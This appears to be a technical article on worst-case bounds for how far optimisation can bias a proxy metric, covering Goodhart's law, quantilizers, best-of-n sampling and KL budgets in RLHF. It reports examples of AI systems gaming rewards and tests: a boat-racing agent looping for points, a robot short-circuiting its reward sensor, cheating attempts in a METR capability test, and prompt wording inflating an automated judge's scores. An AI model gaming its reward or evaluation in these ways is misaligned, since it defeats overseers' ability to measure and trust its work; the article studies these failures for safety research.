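# Worst-case bounds on how far an optimiser can bias a proxy metric

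## The gap between a measured proxy and the true objective

A proxy metric is a measured score that stands in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. Universities count citations because nobody knows how to score good science, and video platforms count minutes watched because they cannot see whether viewers were glad they watched. Such scores often track the objective fairly well until a person or training process starts selecting for high values. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control, and Goodhart's law is a much more general form of that observation. A bias bound quantifies this effect. It is an upper limit on how far the score and the objective can differ on average, given a limit on the optimiser.

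A proxy's good track record does not limit how far it can diverge from the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between the two does not show that the choice with the highest proxy also has the highest target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the target plus an independent discrepancy. If the discrepancy's standard deviation is ε times the target's, the correlation between proxy and target is 1/√(1 + ε²). For discrepancies prone to extreme values, they warn against selecting a top fraction smaller than ε. Under that rule, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting no less than the top 49 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for normally distributed discrepancies, for which they find that the correlation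 among top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection tightens.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, encountered this gap when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Estimates from the same runs differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating attempts, which passed the test without doing the task. Counting these attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

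### Definitions and the gain identity

An outcome can be one answer from a language model or a whole game played by a trained agent. Each outcome has a true value V, which is what matters, and a proxy score U, which is what somebody measures. The error is X = U − V, so a positive error means the proxy score is too high. This notation follows *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studies language models trained with an imperfect reward.

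Errors arise partly because a score carries less information than the thing it scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the proxy as a lossy compression that gives different behaviours the same score. Suppose two answers both score 8, but one is truly worth 8 and the other 3. The errors are then 0 and 5. Optimising the score alone does not favour the better answer, and may favour the worse one if it is easier to produce.

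Two probability distributions over outcomes matter. The reference distribution P describes what happens before optimisation, and it is the distribution on which people checked the proxy. The optimised distribution Q describes what happens after a system has adapted to the proxy. Writing E_P and E_Q for averages under each, the bias is

E_Q[X] − E_P[X],

the average error after optimisation minus the average error before it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same difference to separate an evaluator's original miscalibration from the part that optimisation adds. A proxy that overrates every outcome by the same constant has a large error and no bias at all, and it ranks outcomes exactly as the true objective does. Wahi also cautions that the subtraction U − V makes sense only when both quantities share a declared scale.

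The central identity takes one line. Since V = U − X for every outcome, averaging under Q, averaging under P and subtracting gives

E_Q[V] − E_P[V] = (E_Q[U] − E_P[U]) − (E_Q[X] − E_P[X]).

The gain in the true objective equals the gain in the proxy minus the bias, provided only that the averages exist. The evaluator can observe the proxy gain but normally cannot observe the other two terms. But if a theorem guarantees that the bias is at most B, and the proxy gain exceeds B, the evaluator can conclude that the true objective has risen by at least the difference, without measuring it on the optimised outcomes.

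Wahi illustrates the identity with an example of five outputs. The proxy is nearly accurate on the common outputs but badly overrates two rare ones. One has a reference probability of 3.5 percent, a proxy score of 0.92 and a true worth of 0.40. The other has a probability of 0.5 percent, a score of 1.00 and a true worth of 0.10. The average error under the reference distribution is only −0.008, so a routine check would find little wrong. Wahi then optimises the proxy in several ways, including over a restricted family of distributions that can shift weight in only one direction and by a limited amount, and by best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

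| Optimised distribution | Proxy gain | Bias | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted family at its full budget | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-n as n grows without limit | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.21 |

Best-of-n initially raised the average true value from 0.31 to about 0.68, but selection then concentrated on the most inaccurately scored output. The proxy rose throughout. Someone who knew in advance that the bias could not exceed 0.3 could have confidently accepted the restricted family's result, since a proxy gain of 0.49 would imply a true gain of at least 0.19.

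A large bias is not the same thing as harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where true value and error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b (a larger than b) and covariance c. If an optimiser keeps only outcomes whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The average proxy score is close to m, so the remaining share, (b + c)/(a + b + 2c), is bias. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, four fifths of the proxy gain is real and one fifth is bias. These shares stay the same as the threshold rises, while the real gain and the bias both grow without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outcomes falls to zero. They reserve "strong" for cases where optimisation drives the goal to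 its minimum, and they give an example with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

### Three meanings of manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" for at least three different things an optimiser can do to a score, and the mathematics treats them differently.

An optimiser can choose which outcomes occur. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat racing game that learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The scoring rule worked as its designers wrote it. The agent changed only the distribution over outcomes, from P to Q, while U and V stayed fixed as functions of the outcome.

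An optimiser can also corrupt the data used to compute the score. An agent does this when it hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, as does a teacher who alters grades after an exam without changing what the pupils have learned. Statisticians call the replacement of part of a dataset with an adversary's values "contamination", and their theory of it long predates reward hacking.

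An optimiser can also change how the outcome looks to the evaluator without changing the outcome itself. Wahi reports that revising a prompt to use an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. If the quality of the rationales did not change either, the true gain is zero and, by the identity, the whole 56.9-point rise is bias.

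The boundaries between choosing an outcome, corrupting the data and changing the presentation depend partly on how outcomes are defined. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Standing there both selects an outcome and corrupts the robot's data. Their formal model handles this by letting the corruption depend on the agent's state, so a hijacked channel is a set of states where observed and true reward differ greatly. Presentation fits the same way if the description of an outcome includes its wording, and the gain identity then covers all three.

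Once outcomes include tampered records, the reference distribution P must include the probability of tampering before optimisation, which may be zero. Under several standard budgets on how far Q can move from P, Q cannot give any probability to outcomes that have probability zero under P. A guarantee based on such a budget therefore excludes new kinds of tampering by assumption and does not bound their effect, so someone must show separately that the system cannot reach them.

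### What "worst case" means

A budget limits the optimiser and so determines the set of optimised distributions Q it could produce. The worst-case bias is the supremum of E_Q[X] − E_P[X] over that set. A bias bound is any number at least that large.

The definition does not refer to intent. Wahi observes that an optimiser need not represent the evaluator's weakness, since keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently large and rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody put an adversary there. A bound over the whole budget holds for any optimiser that stays within that budget, whether it is clumsy or deceptive.

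Worst-case bounds are pessimistic. A real optimiser maximises U, and the outcomes with the highest U are not in general those with the highest X, because V varies too. The size of the budget is also a poor guide to how much bias a particular system will produce. Wahi gives a small counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all truly worth 0, of which the proxy gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. An optimiser that shifts the probabilities a long way, to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), takes weight away from the overrated output, so its bias is negative. One that shifts them only slightly, to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), raises the average error from 0.33 to 0.40. Worst-case bounds ignore the direction of the shift, so they overstate the bias of a system that moves far in a harmless direction.

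*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to improve the true objective. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the objective plus random error, so a very high score comes partly from a high error and the selected outcomes are worse than their scores suggest. Choosing basketball players on height alone has this problem. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and objective no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds the design tolerance of the instrument that measures it. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the objective but does not cause it. For example, carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of metric. In one possibly apocryphal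 story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

A bias bound limits the total shift in average error, so it does not depend on which of these mechanisms is at work. Regressional and extremal effects require only a change from P to Q, with U and V unchanged. The bound also covers causal and adversarial effects if the description of an outcome includes what the regulator or the other agent does to the world and to the record, and if the budget limits those acts as well. The requirement on the budget is hard to meet, and it is where a formally correct bound seems most likely to mislead.

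### Why a bound always needs an assumption

If the optimiser's budget is unlimited, Q can be any distribution. The optimiser can then put all the probability on the outcome with the largest error, which makes the bias equal to that error minus the average error under P. If errors have no upper limit, the bias has no upper limit either.

Suppose instead that the error of every outcome lies between −b and b. The average error under Q is at most b and the average under P is at least −b, so the bias is at most 2b. No smaller bound holds in general. If one rare outcome under P has error b and all the others have error −b, an optimiser that always produces the rare outcome creates a bias that approaches 2b as that outcome's probability under P approaches zero. Wahi gives a finer bound on the change in average error, which is the width of the interval containing the errors, here 2b, times the total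 variation distance between P and Q. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any event. It is at most 1, which gives the 2b bound again, and when it is 0.1 the bias is at most 0.2b.

Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a uniform limit b on the error between observed and true reward, but rejected this because all of their motivating examples violate any small limit. In one, a boat going in circles collects a high observed reward and a true reward near zero. When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, errors like this force b towards 1. The limit guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the proxy gains more than 2b. With b near 1, the proxy would have to gain nearly 2, but it can gain at most 1, so the limit cannot guarantee any improvement.

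Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every reward function and every corruption of it is possible. Then any policy's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy for the world it is actually in, is at least half that of the policy with the largest worst-case regret. This is because each world with true reward R has a mirror world with true reward 1 − R, and corruption can make the observed rewards in the two worlds identical. An agent therefore acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly one per step, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

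Useful bounds therefore combine a fact about errors under the reference distribution with a limit on how far the optimiser moves away from it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if the person choosing doesn't know which apple is bad, but someone who optimises as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones. Possible limits include a cap on how much more likely any outcome may become and a ceiling on some statistical distance between the reference distribution and the optimiser's distribution. Each requires a different fact about the errors.

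Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the true goal of a general-purpose AI system cannot be expressed mathematically, so nobody can know the distribution of extreme errors or locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle. This is a serious objection to bounds that rest on how rare extreme errors are. It is weaker against bounds that need only the average error, because an evaluator who can judge single outcomes, even slowly and expensively, can estimate that average from a sample drawn from P without a formula for V. However, the sample may contain none of the rare errors that matter most.

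### A running example

We can compare different budgets using a small example in which, under the reference distribution, 99 percent of outcomes have error 0 and 1 percent have error 10. For instance, an automatic grader might mark 99 answers in a hundred correctly but give ten undeserved points to the one that contains a phrase it overvalues.

The mean error is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.995. The grader is good by ordinary standards, since it overscores answers by a tenth of a point on average. A teacher who rechecks 100 answers drawn at random has a 37 percent chance of missing the flaw.

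If an optimiser raises the share of flawed answers from 1 percent to q, the average error becomes 10q and the bias is 10q − 0.1. At q = 5 percent, the bias is 0.4. An unrestricted optimiser can make every answer flawed, which gives a bias of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The uniform bound with b = 10 gives 20, about twice the actual maximum, because it allows for errors of −10 that never occur. The total variation bound gives exactly 9.9, which is the width of the error interval (10) multiplied by the total variation distance (0.99).

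In this example, every budget limits q. Suppose the average score rises by 3 points. If a budget guarantees that at most 10 percent of answers are flawed, the bias is at most 0.9 points and the answers have truly improved by at least 2.1 points. With no limit on q, the answers could have truly worsened by as much as 6.9 points despite the same rise in score.

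## Limits on how much more likely the optimiser can make any outcome

A density-ratio cap limits how many times more likely the optimiser can make any single outcome. Let q now be a number between 0 and 1, and require that

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every outcome x.

With q = 0.1, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference distribution P can have a probability of at most 1 in 100 after optimisation. At q = 1 the optimiser cannot change anything, because no outcome can gain probability and the total must remain 1. A smaller q gives the optimiser more freedom, but outcomes with zero probability under P stay impossible at any q.

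### How fast a hidden cost can grow

Suppose every outcome carries some cost c(x) that is never negative. Under the cap,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ P(x)c(x)/q = E_P[c]/q.

Each term of the sum grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so the whole sum does too. This bound holds even if the evaluator does not know which outcomes are costly. In the grader example, the error is never negative, so it can serve as the cost. Its average is 0.1 under the reference distribution, so it is at most 1.0 under a cap with q = 0.1, and the bias is at most 0.9.

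The cap Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q is also necessary to ensure that Q raises the average of every non-negative cost by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose a cost equals 1 at a single outcome x and 0 everywhere else. Its averages under P and Q are P(x) and Q(x), so limiting the increase to a factor of 1/q means that Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

The argument fails when errors can be positive or negative. If a proxy overrates half of all outcomes by 5 points and underrates the other half by 5, its average error is 0, but an optimiser with q = 0.5 can avoid the underrated outcomes and reach an average error of 5. Counting only the overrating fixes this. The average of max(X, 0) under P is 2.5, and dividing by q gives 5, which matches the optimiser's average error.

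### The exact worst case

The average error is largest when the optimiser raises the probabilities of the outcomes with the largest errors to the maximum the cap allows, starting with the worst. It has no probability left to assign once the combined reference probability of these outcomes reaches q. The worst-case average error is therefore the average over the worst q-fraction of outcomes, which financial mathematicians call expected shortfall.

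The proof is short. Let t be the error at the edge of the worst q-fraction. For any Q that obeys the cap,

E_Q[X] ≤ t + E_Q[max(X − t, 0)] ≤ t + E_P[max(X − t, 0)]/q.

The first inequality holds because X never exceeds t + max(X − t, 0), and the second is the cost bound applied to the excess over t. The right-hand side equals the average of X over the worst q-fraction, and the optimiser described above reaches it. Subtracting E_P[X] gives the largest possible bias. In the grader example with q = 0.1, the worst tenth contains all the flawed answers (1 percent of the total) and some correct ones (9 percent). Its average error is 1.0, so the bias is 0.9 and the cost bound is exact here.

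*An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (Herdegen and Munari, 2023) proves the result for every distribution with a finite mean. This is a weak requirement, which even some distributions with infinite variance meet. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is x^(−1.5) for all x above 1. The error then has infinite variance, but its mean is 3 and the mean of its worst 1 percent is about 65. A cap with q = 0.01 therefore limits the bias to about 62.

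Herdegen and Munari also show that if a score is the sum of several parts, the expected shortfall of the total error is at most the sum of the expected shortfalls of the parts' errors. An evaluator can therefore bound each part separately and add the results, without knowing whether the parts tend to fail together.

### When only the standard deviation is available

Sometimes an evaluator knows the standard deviation σ of the errors but little about their shape. Let w = Q/P be the density ratio, which averages 1 under P, and let μ be the average error under P. The bias is the covariance of w and X:

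E_Q[X] − E_P[X] = E_P[(w − 1)(X − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. Since w is at most 1/q and averages 1, its mean square is at most 1/q and its variance at most 1/q − 1. Hence

bias ≤ σ√((1 − q)/q).

No smaller bound holds for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) gives the matching formula for the largest expected shortfall and credits earlier work on portfolio risk. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) traces formulas of this kind to Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. It adds that there is generally no explicit formula when evaluators know the mean and some higher moment instead of the variance. Robust statisticians use the same inequality under the name "resilience".

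*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the distribution that attains the bound, which puts probability q on μ + σ√((1 − q)/q) and the rest on μ − σ√(q/(1 − q)). With the grader's mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.995, setting q = 0.01 makes these values 10 and 0. This is the grader's own error distribution, so the bound is exact at q = 0.01. At q = 0.1, the extremal distribution has errors of about 3.1 on a tenth of outcomes and −0.2 on the rest. The grader's errors are distributed very differently, and the bound is more than three times too large.

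| q | Actual worst-case bias | Bound from the average error | Bound from the standard deviation (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.90 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 31.45 |

The actual worst case stops growing below q = 0.01 because every answer is already flawed. Both bounds keep rising because neither accounts for the limit of 10 on the error.

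### Quantilizers

A designer can build the cap into the optimiser. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a system that ranks possible actions by expected proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The fraction is measured under a reference distribution, which might be how likely a person is to take each action. An action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution, and an action below it gets probability zero. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action in that distribution.

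Taylor's first result is that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 incurs on average at most 10 times the cost of the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. MIRI uses this to answer the worry that a system with modest aims might achieve them by building a ruthless maximiser. If people would build one only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten thousand.

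Her second result is that quantilizers are optimal when the designer knows nothing about the cost except its average k under the reference distribution P. Any other strategy S has some largest density ratio relative to P, written 1/q. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the outcome x where S reaches that ratio. A cost of k/P(x) there averages k under P, as required, and k/q under S. So S cannot guarantee a true value above E_S[U] − k/q, where E_S[U] is its proxy average. The quantilizer with the same q guarantees at least its own proxy average minus k/q. That average is at least as high as S's because the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked outcomes as much probability as the ratio allows.

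If S ever takes an action that has probability zero under the reference distribution, nothing limits the resulting harm. Carey (2019) points out in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that this affects many methods that combine optimisation with imitation. For example, a system that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of score and human-likeness has no guarantee when actions are continuous, because each action then has probability zero under the reference distribution.

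Both of Taylor's results assume that the proxy never underrates an outcome. Carey relaxes this assumption. If the proxy underrates outcomes by at most b, adding b to every error makes all errors non-negative, and the cost bound becomes

E_Q[X] ≤ k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, allowing underrating of up to 2 points raises the limit from 1 to 19. If underrating is unlimited, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee, because huge underrating of some rare outcomes can cancel huge overrating of others in the reference average. When overrating is limited but underrating is not, Carey finds that either pure optimisation or pure imitation offers a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them. These problems arise when the evaluator knows only the net average error. An evaluator who knows the average of max(X, 0) can still divide it by q to get a limit, however badly the proxy underrates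 other outcomes.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human games and compared them with reinforcement learning on the proxy and with imitation of all the games. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Compared with imitation, quantilizers did substantially better in the hopping task at q = 0.01 but somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. The theorem applied only to pinball, so the successes elsewhere must have another explanation.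 The networks also only approximated a quantilizer and were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand games.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling obeys a density-ratio cap of n. It can return x only if x appears among the n draws, so

Q(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(x))ⁿ ≤ nP(x).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the middle expression, divided by P(x), to measure how far best-of-n moves from the reference distribution, so every bound above applies with q = 1/n. If the grader's flawed answers always outscore correct ones, best-of-10 returns a flawed answer 9.6 percent of the time, which gives a bias of 0.86 against a limit of 0.9. Best-of-100 returns one 63 percent of the time, which gives a bias of 6.2 against a limit of 9.9.

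Best-of-n allows a tighter standard-deviation bound because it makes all but the very highest scores less than n times as likely. A more general formula by Li, for averages that put more weight on higher ranks, limits the bias to σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1). For n = 10 this is 2.06σ, compared with 3σ from the cap alone.

A quantilizer achieves a higher average score than best-of-n sampling under the same cap on how much more likely any outcome can become. If reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, best-of-10 averages 90.9, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 95. Both methods make the highest-scoring outcomes about ten times as likely, so any expected harm concentrated in those outcomes also grows about tenfold.

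### Choosing q

The theorem gives a designer who knows k a principle for choosing q, contrary to critics' objection that q has to be set by hand without one. The guaranteed true value is the average proxy score of the top q-fraction minus k/q. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that the average hidden cost is 0.5 points.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest average cost | Guaranteed true value |
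|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

The best choice is q = 0.1, where the cut-off score and the guaranteed value are both 90. In general, lowering the cut-off slightly improves the guarantee as long as the newly admitted outcomes score above the current guaranteed value, so the best cut-off equals the guaranteed value.

The designer must now estimate k instead of choosing q directly, and k is easy to underestimate when it comes from rare outcomes. If the designer believed that k was 0.02, the same rule would give q = 0.02 and a guaranteed true value of 98. With the real k of 0.5, the guarantee would be only 99 − 25 = 74. A teacher who checks 100 answers and misses the grader's flaw would estimate k as 0, and the rule would then set no limit on optimisation.

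Some people suggest discarding the very top scores as well, for instance by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This makes sense only if the designer has reason to believe that the highest scores are the most suspect. If the harm could occur at any score, it does worse than sampling from the top tenth, because it has the same density-ratio cap and a lower average score.

### Limited bits and practical difficulties

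Another objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶. Suppose the reference distribution favours short descriptions, so that an n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Every strategy in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution then scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a list of a few times 2ⁿ strategies drawn at random from the reference distribution very probably contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ, and an optimiser can specify its position in the list with little more than n bits. On this view, anyone who doubts that restricting an AI system's output makes it safe should also doubt that quantilizers are safe.

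The equivalence is about how high a score each system can reach. A quantilizer is safe only if its reference distribution causes little harm on average, and there is no reason to expect that of random short programs. An optimiser with a fixed list returns the same strategy every time, so its density ratio may be enormous. Drawing a fresh list each time restores the cap on that ratio, because the procedure is then best-of-n. But the objection is correct that a small number of bits allows a lot of selection. When q is one in a million, a disaster that occurs once in a million reference decisions could become certain.

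People also dispute whether a quantilizer can be built. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train one is an open problem.

A system can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the reference distribution P, ranking them by the proxy and returning one of the top m at random. It returns any action x with probability at most NP(x)/m, because x appears NP(x) times among the draws on average and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of being returned. Drawing 100 actions and choosing among the best 10 therefore makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it was under P. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this method averages 94.6, nearly as much as the ideal quantilizer.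 The method requires a lot of computation when q is small. To select as strongly as a cap of a million allows, the system must draw and score about a million actions for each decision.

The designer also needs a reference distribution that is safe and can be sampled. In practice this would probably be a model trained to imitate people, and the cap would multiply its errors. If the model takes some harmful action three times as often as people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 using that model could take it thirty times as often as people do. Repeated use weakens the guarantee further, because the caps on successive decisions multiply.

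## KL divergence budgets and the need for light-tailed errors

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Since density-ratio caps on successive choices multiply, training that may double the probability of any token may make a 100-token answer 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Developers of language models usually limit an average instead. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the optimised distribution Q from the reference distribution P is

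KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(x)/P(x))],

the average log density ratio over the outcomes that the optimised system actually produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A system that made everything it produces e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as before would have moved exactly 1 nat.

### Why training on a learned reward uses KL divergence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers and then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is the proxy U. Training maximises

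E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P),

where P is the language model before this stage and β is the price of each nat. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is still accurate. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into a budget of K nats.

KL divergence is easy to measure. The divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, which a developer can estimate from the two models' token probabilities without knowing anything about the reward model's errors. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The optimal distribution under a KL penalty also has a simple formula, Q(x) ∝ P(x)e^{U(x)/β}, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes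 that a fixed budget leads to a solution of the same form. This distribution favours higher scores smoothly, whereas a quantilizer discards everything below a cut-off.

A density-ratio cap implies a KL budget, because KL divergence is the average log ratio under Q, and the log ratio never exceeds log(1/q). A cap with q = 0.1 allows at most 2.3 nats. A KL budget does not imply a density-ratio cap, because it permits enormous ratios on outcomes that Q seldom produces. For example, an outcome with probability one in a trillion under P and one in a million under Q is a million times as likely under Q, but it adds only 0.000014 nats to the divergence.

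Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training on rule-based rewards that improved reasoning without any KL term, and describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. The bounds below still apply to such systems because they depend on the trained system's final KL divergence, whether or not training penalised it.

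### The bound for light-tailed errors

The derivation starts from an inequality named after Donsker and Varadhan. For any function f of the outcome,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^f].

To prove it, let Z = E_P[e^f] and define a third distribution T(x) = P(x)e^{f(x)}/Z. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

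Now let f = λ(X − μ), where X is the error, μ is its average under P and λ is any positive number. Dividing by λ gives

bias ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) log E_P[e^{λ(X−μ)}].

The last term depends on how common large errors are under the reference distribution. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if log E_P[e^{λ(X−μ)}] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which is what a normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies with equality. The bound is then K/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and

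bias ≤ σ√(2K).

A KL budget of 2 nats limits the bias to at most 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats limits it to at most 4σ. No smaller bound holds for normal errors, because shifting a normal distribution upwards by δ uses δ²/(2σ²) nats and creates a bias of exactly δ. Mroueh applies the same inequality to the reward itself and points out that no better training algorithm can exceed the resulting limit on reward gains.

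Suppose that true value and error are independent and normal with variances 1 and 0.25, and that an optimiser uses a KL budget of 2 nats to raise the proxy as much as possible. The proxy rises by 2.24 points. The error's scale is 0.5, so the bias is at most 1, and an evaluator can conclude that the true value has risen by at least 1.24. The true value has actually risen by 1.79 and the bias is 0.45, because the optimiser used most of its budget to raise the true value.

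Errors confined to an interval are sub-Gaussian, with a scale of at most half the interval's width. If every error lies between −b and b, the bias is at most b√(2K), which is tighter than the general limit of 2b when K is below 2 nats. But a reward model usually ends in a linear layer that can output any number, so Mroueh considers a bounded reward unrealistic.

A weaker condition covers somewhat heavier tails. An error is sub-gamma, with variance factor σ² and scale c, if

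log E_P[e^{λ(X−μ)}] ≤ λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c.

Substituting u = λ/(1 − cλ) turns the bound into cK + K/u + uσ²/2, and the best choice of u gives

bias ≤ σ√(2K) + cK.

An exponential distribution with mean 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1 and c = 1. At 2 nats the bound is 4, and the actual worst case is about 3.5, compared with 2 for a normal distribution with the same variance. At 8 nats the worst case is 10.4, compared with 4 for the normal distribution. The extra term grows in proportion to the budget, so it eventually dominates.

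### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no training and no penalty, but it has a KL divergence that depends only on n. Suppose no two outcomes share a score, and let u be an outcome's rank under the reference distribution, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Ranks are uniform under P. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nu^(n−1). The divergence is therefore the average of log(nu^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

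KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Earlier researchers had treated this formula as exact, but it is an upper bound when outcomes tie or when there are only finitely many. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proved the bound for finite sets of outcomes with distinct scores, and Mroueh extended it to tied scores.

The next table assumes that errors are normal with standard deviation σ and that every outcome has the same true value, so selection acts only on the error. The last column gives the limit for an evaluator who knows σ but nothing about the tails.

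| n | KL (nats) | Actual bias | Light-tailed bound | Bound from the standard deviation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ | 2.06σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 7.02σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 22.34σ |

Knowing that the tails are light makes little difference at n = 10 and a great deal at n = 1,000.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a softer version of best-of-n that draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score times a constant. When the constant is zero, the method samples from the reference distribution, and as the constant grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In their experiments, softening reduced overoptimisation, especially with poor proxies.

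### Why the standard deviation cannot replace the sub-Gaussian scale

It is tempting to estimate the standard deviation of the errors and put it into σ√(2K). For any distribution except a few well-behaved ones this gives a number that is not a bound. In the grader example, raising the share of flawed answers from 1 to 10 percent costs

0.1 log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.99) = 0.144 nats

and creates a bias of 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.995, so the mistaken formula "bounds" the bias at 0.995 × √0.289 = 0.53.

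The sub-Gaussian scale has to cover every value of λ, including large ones that give most of the weight to the rare flawed answers. When an error takes just two values a distance w apart, and the higher one has probability p, the smallest valid scale is

w√((1 − 2p)/(2 log((1 − p)/p))).

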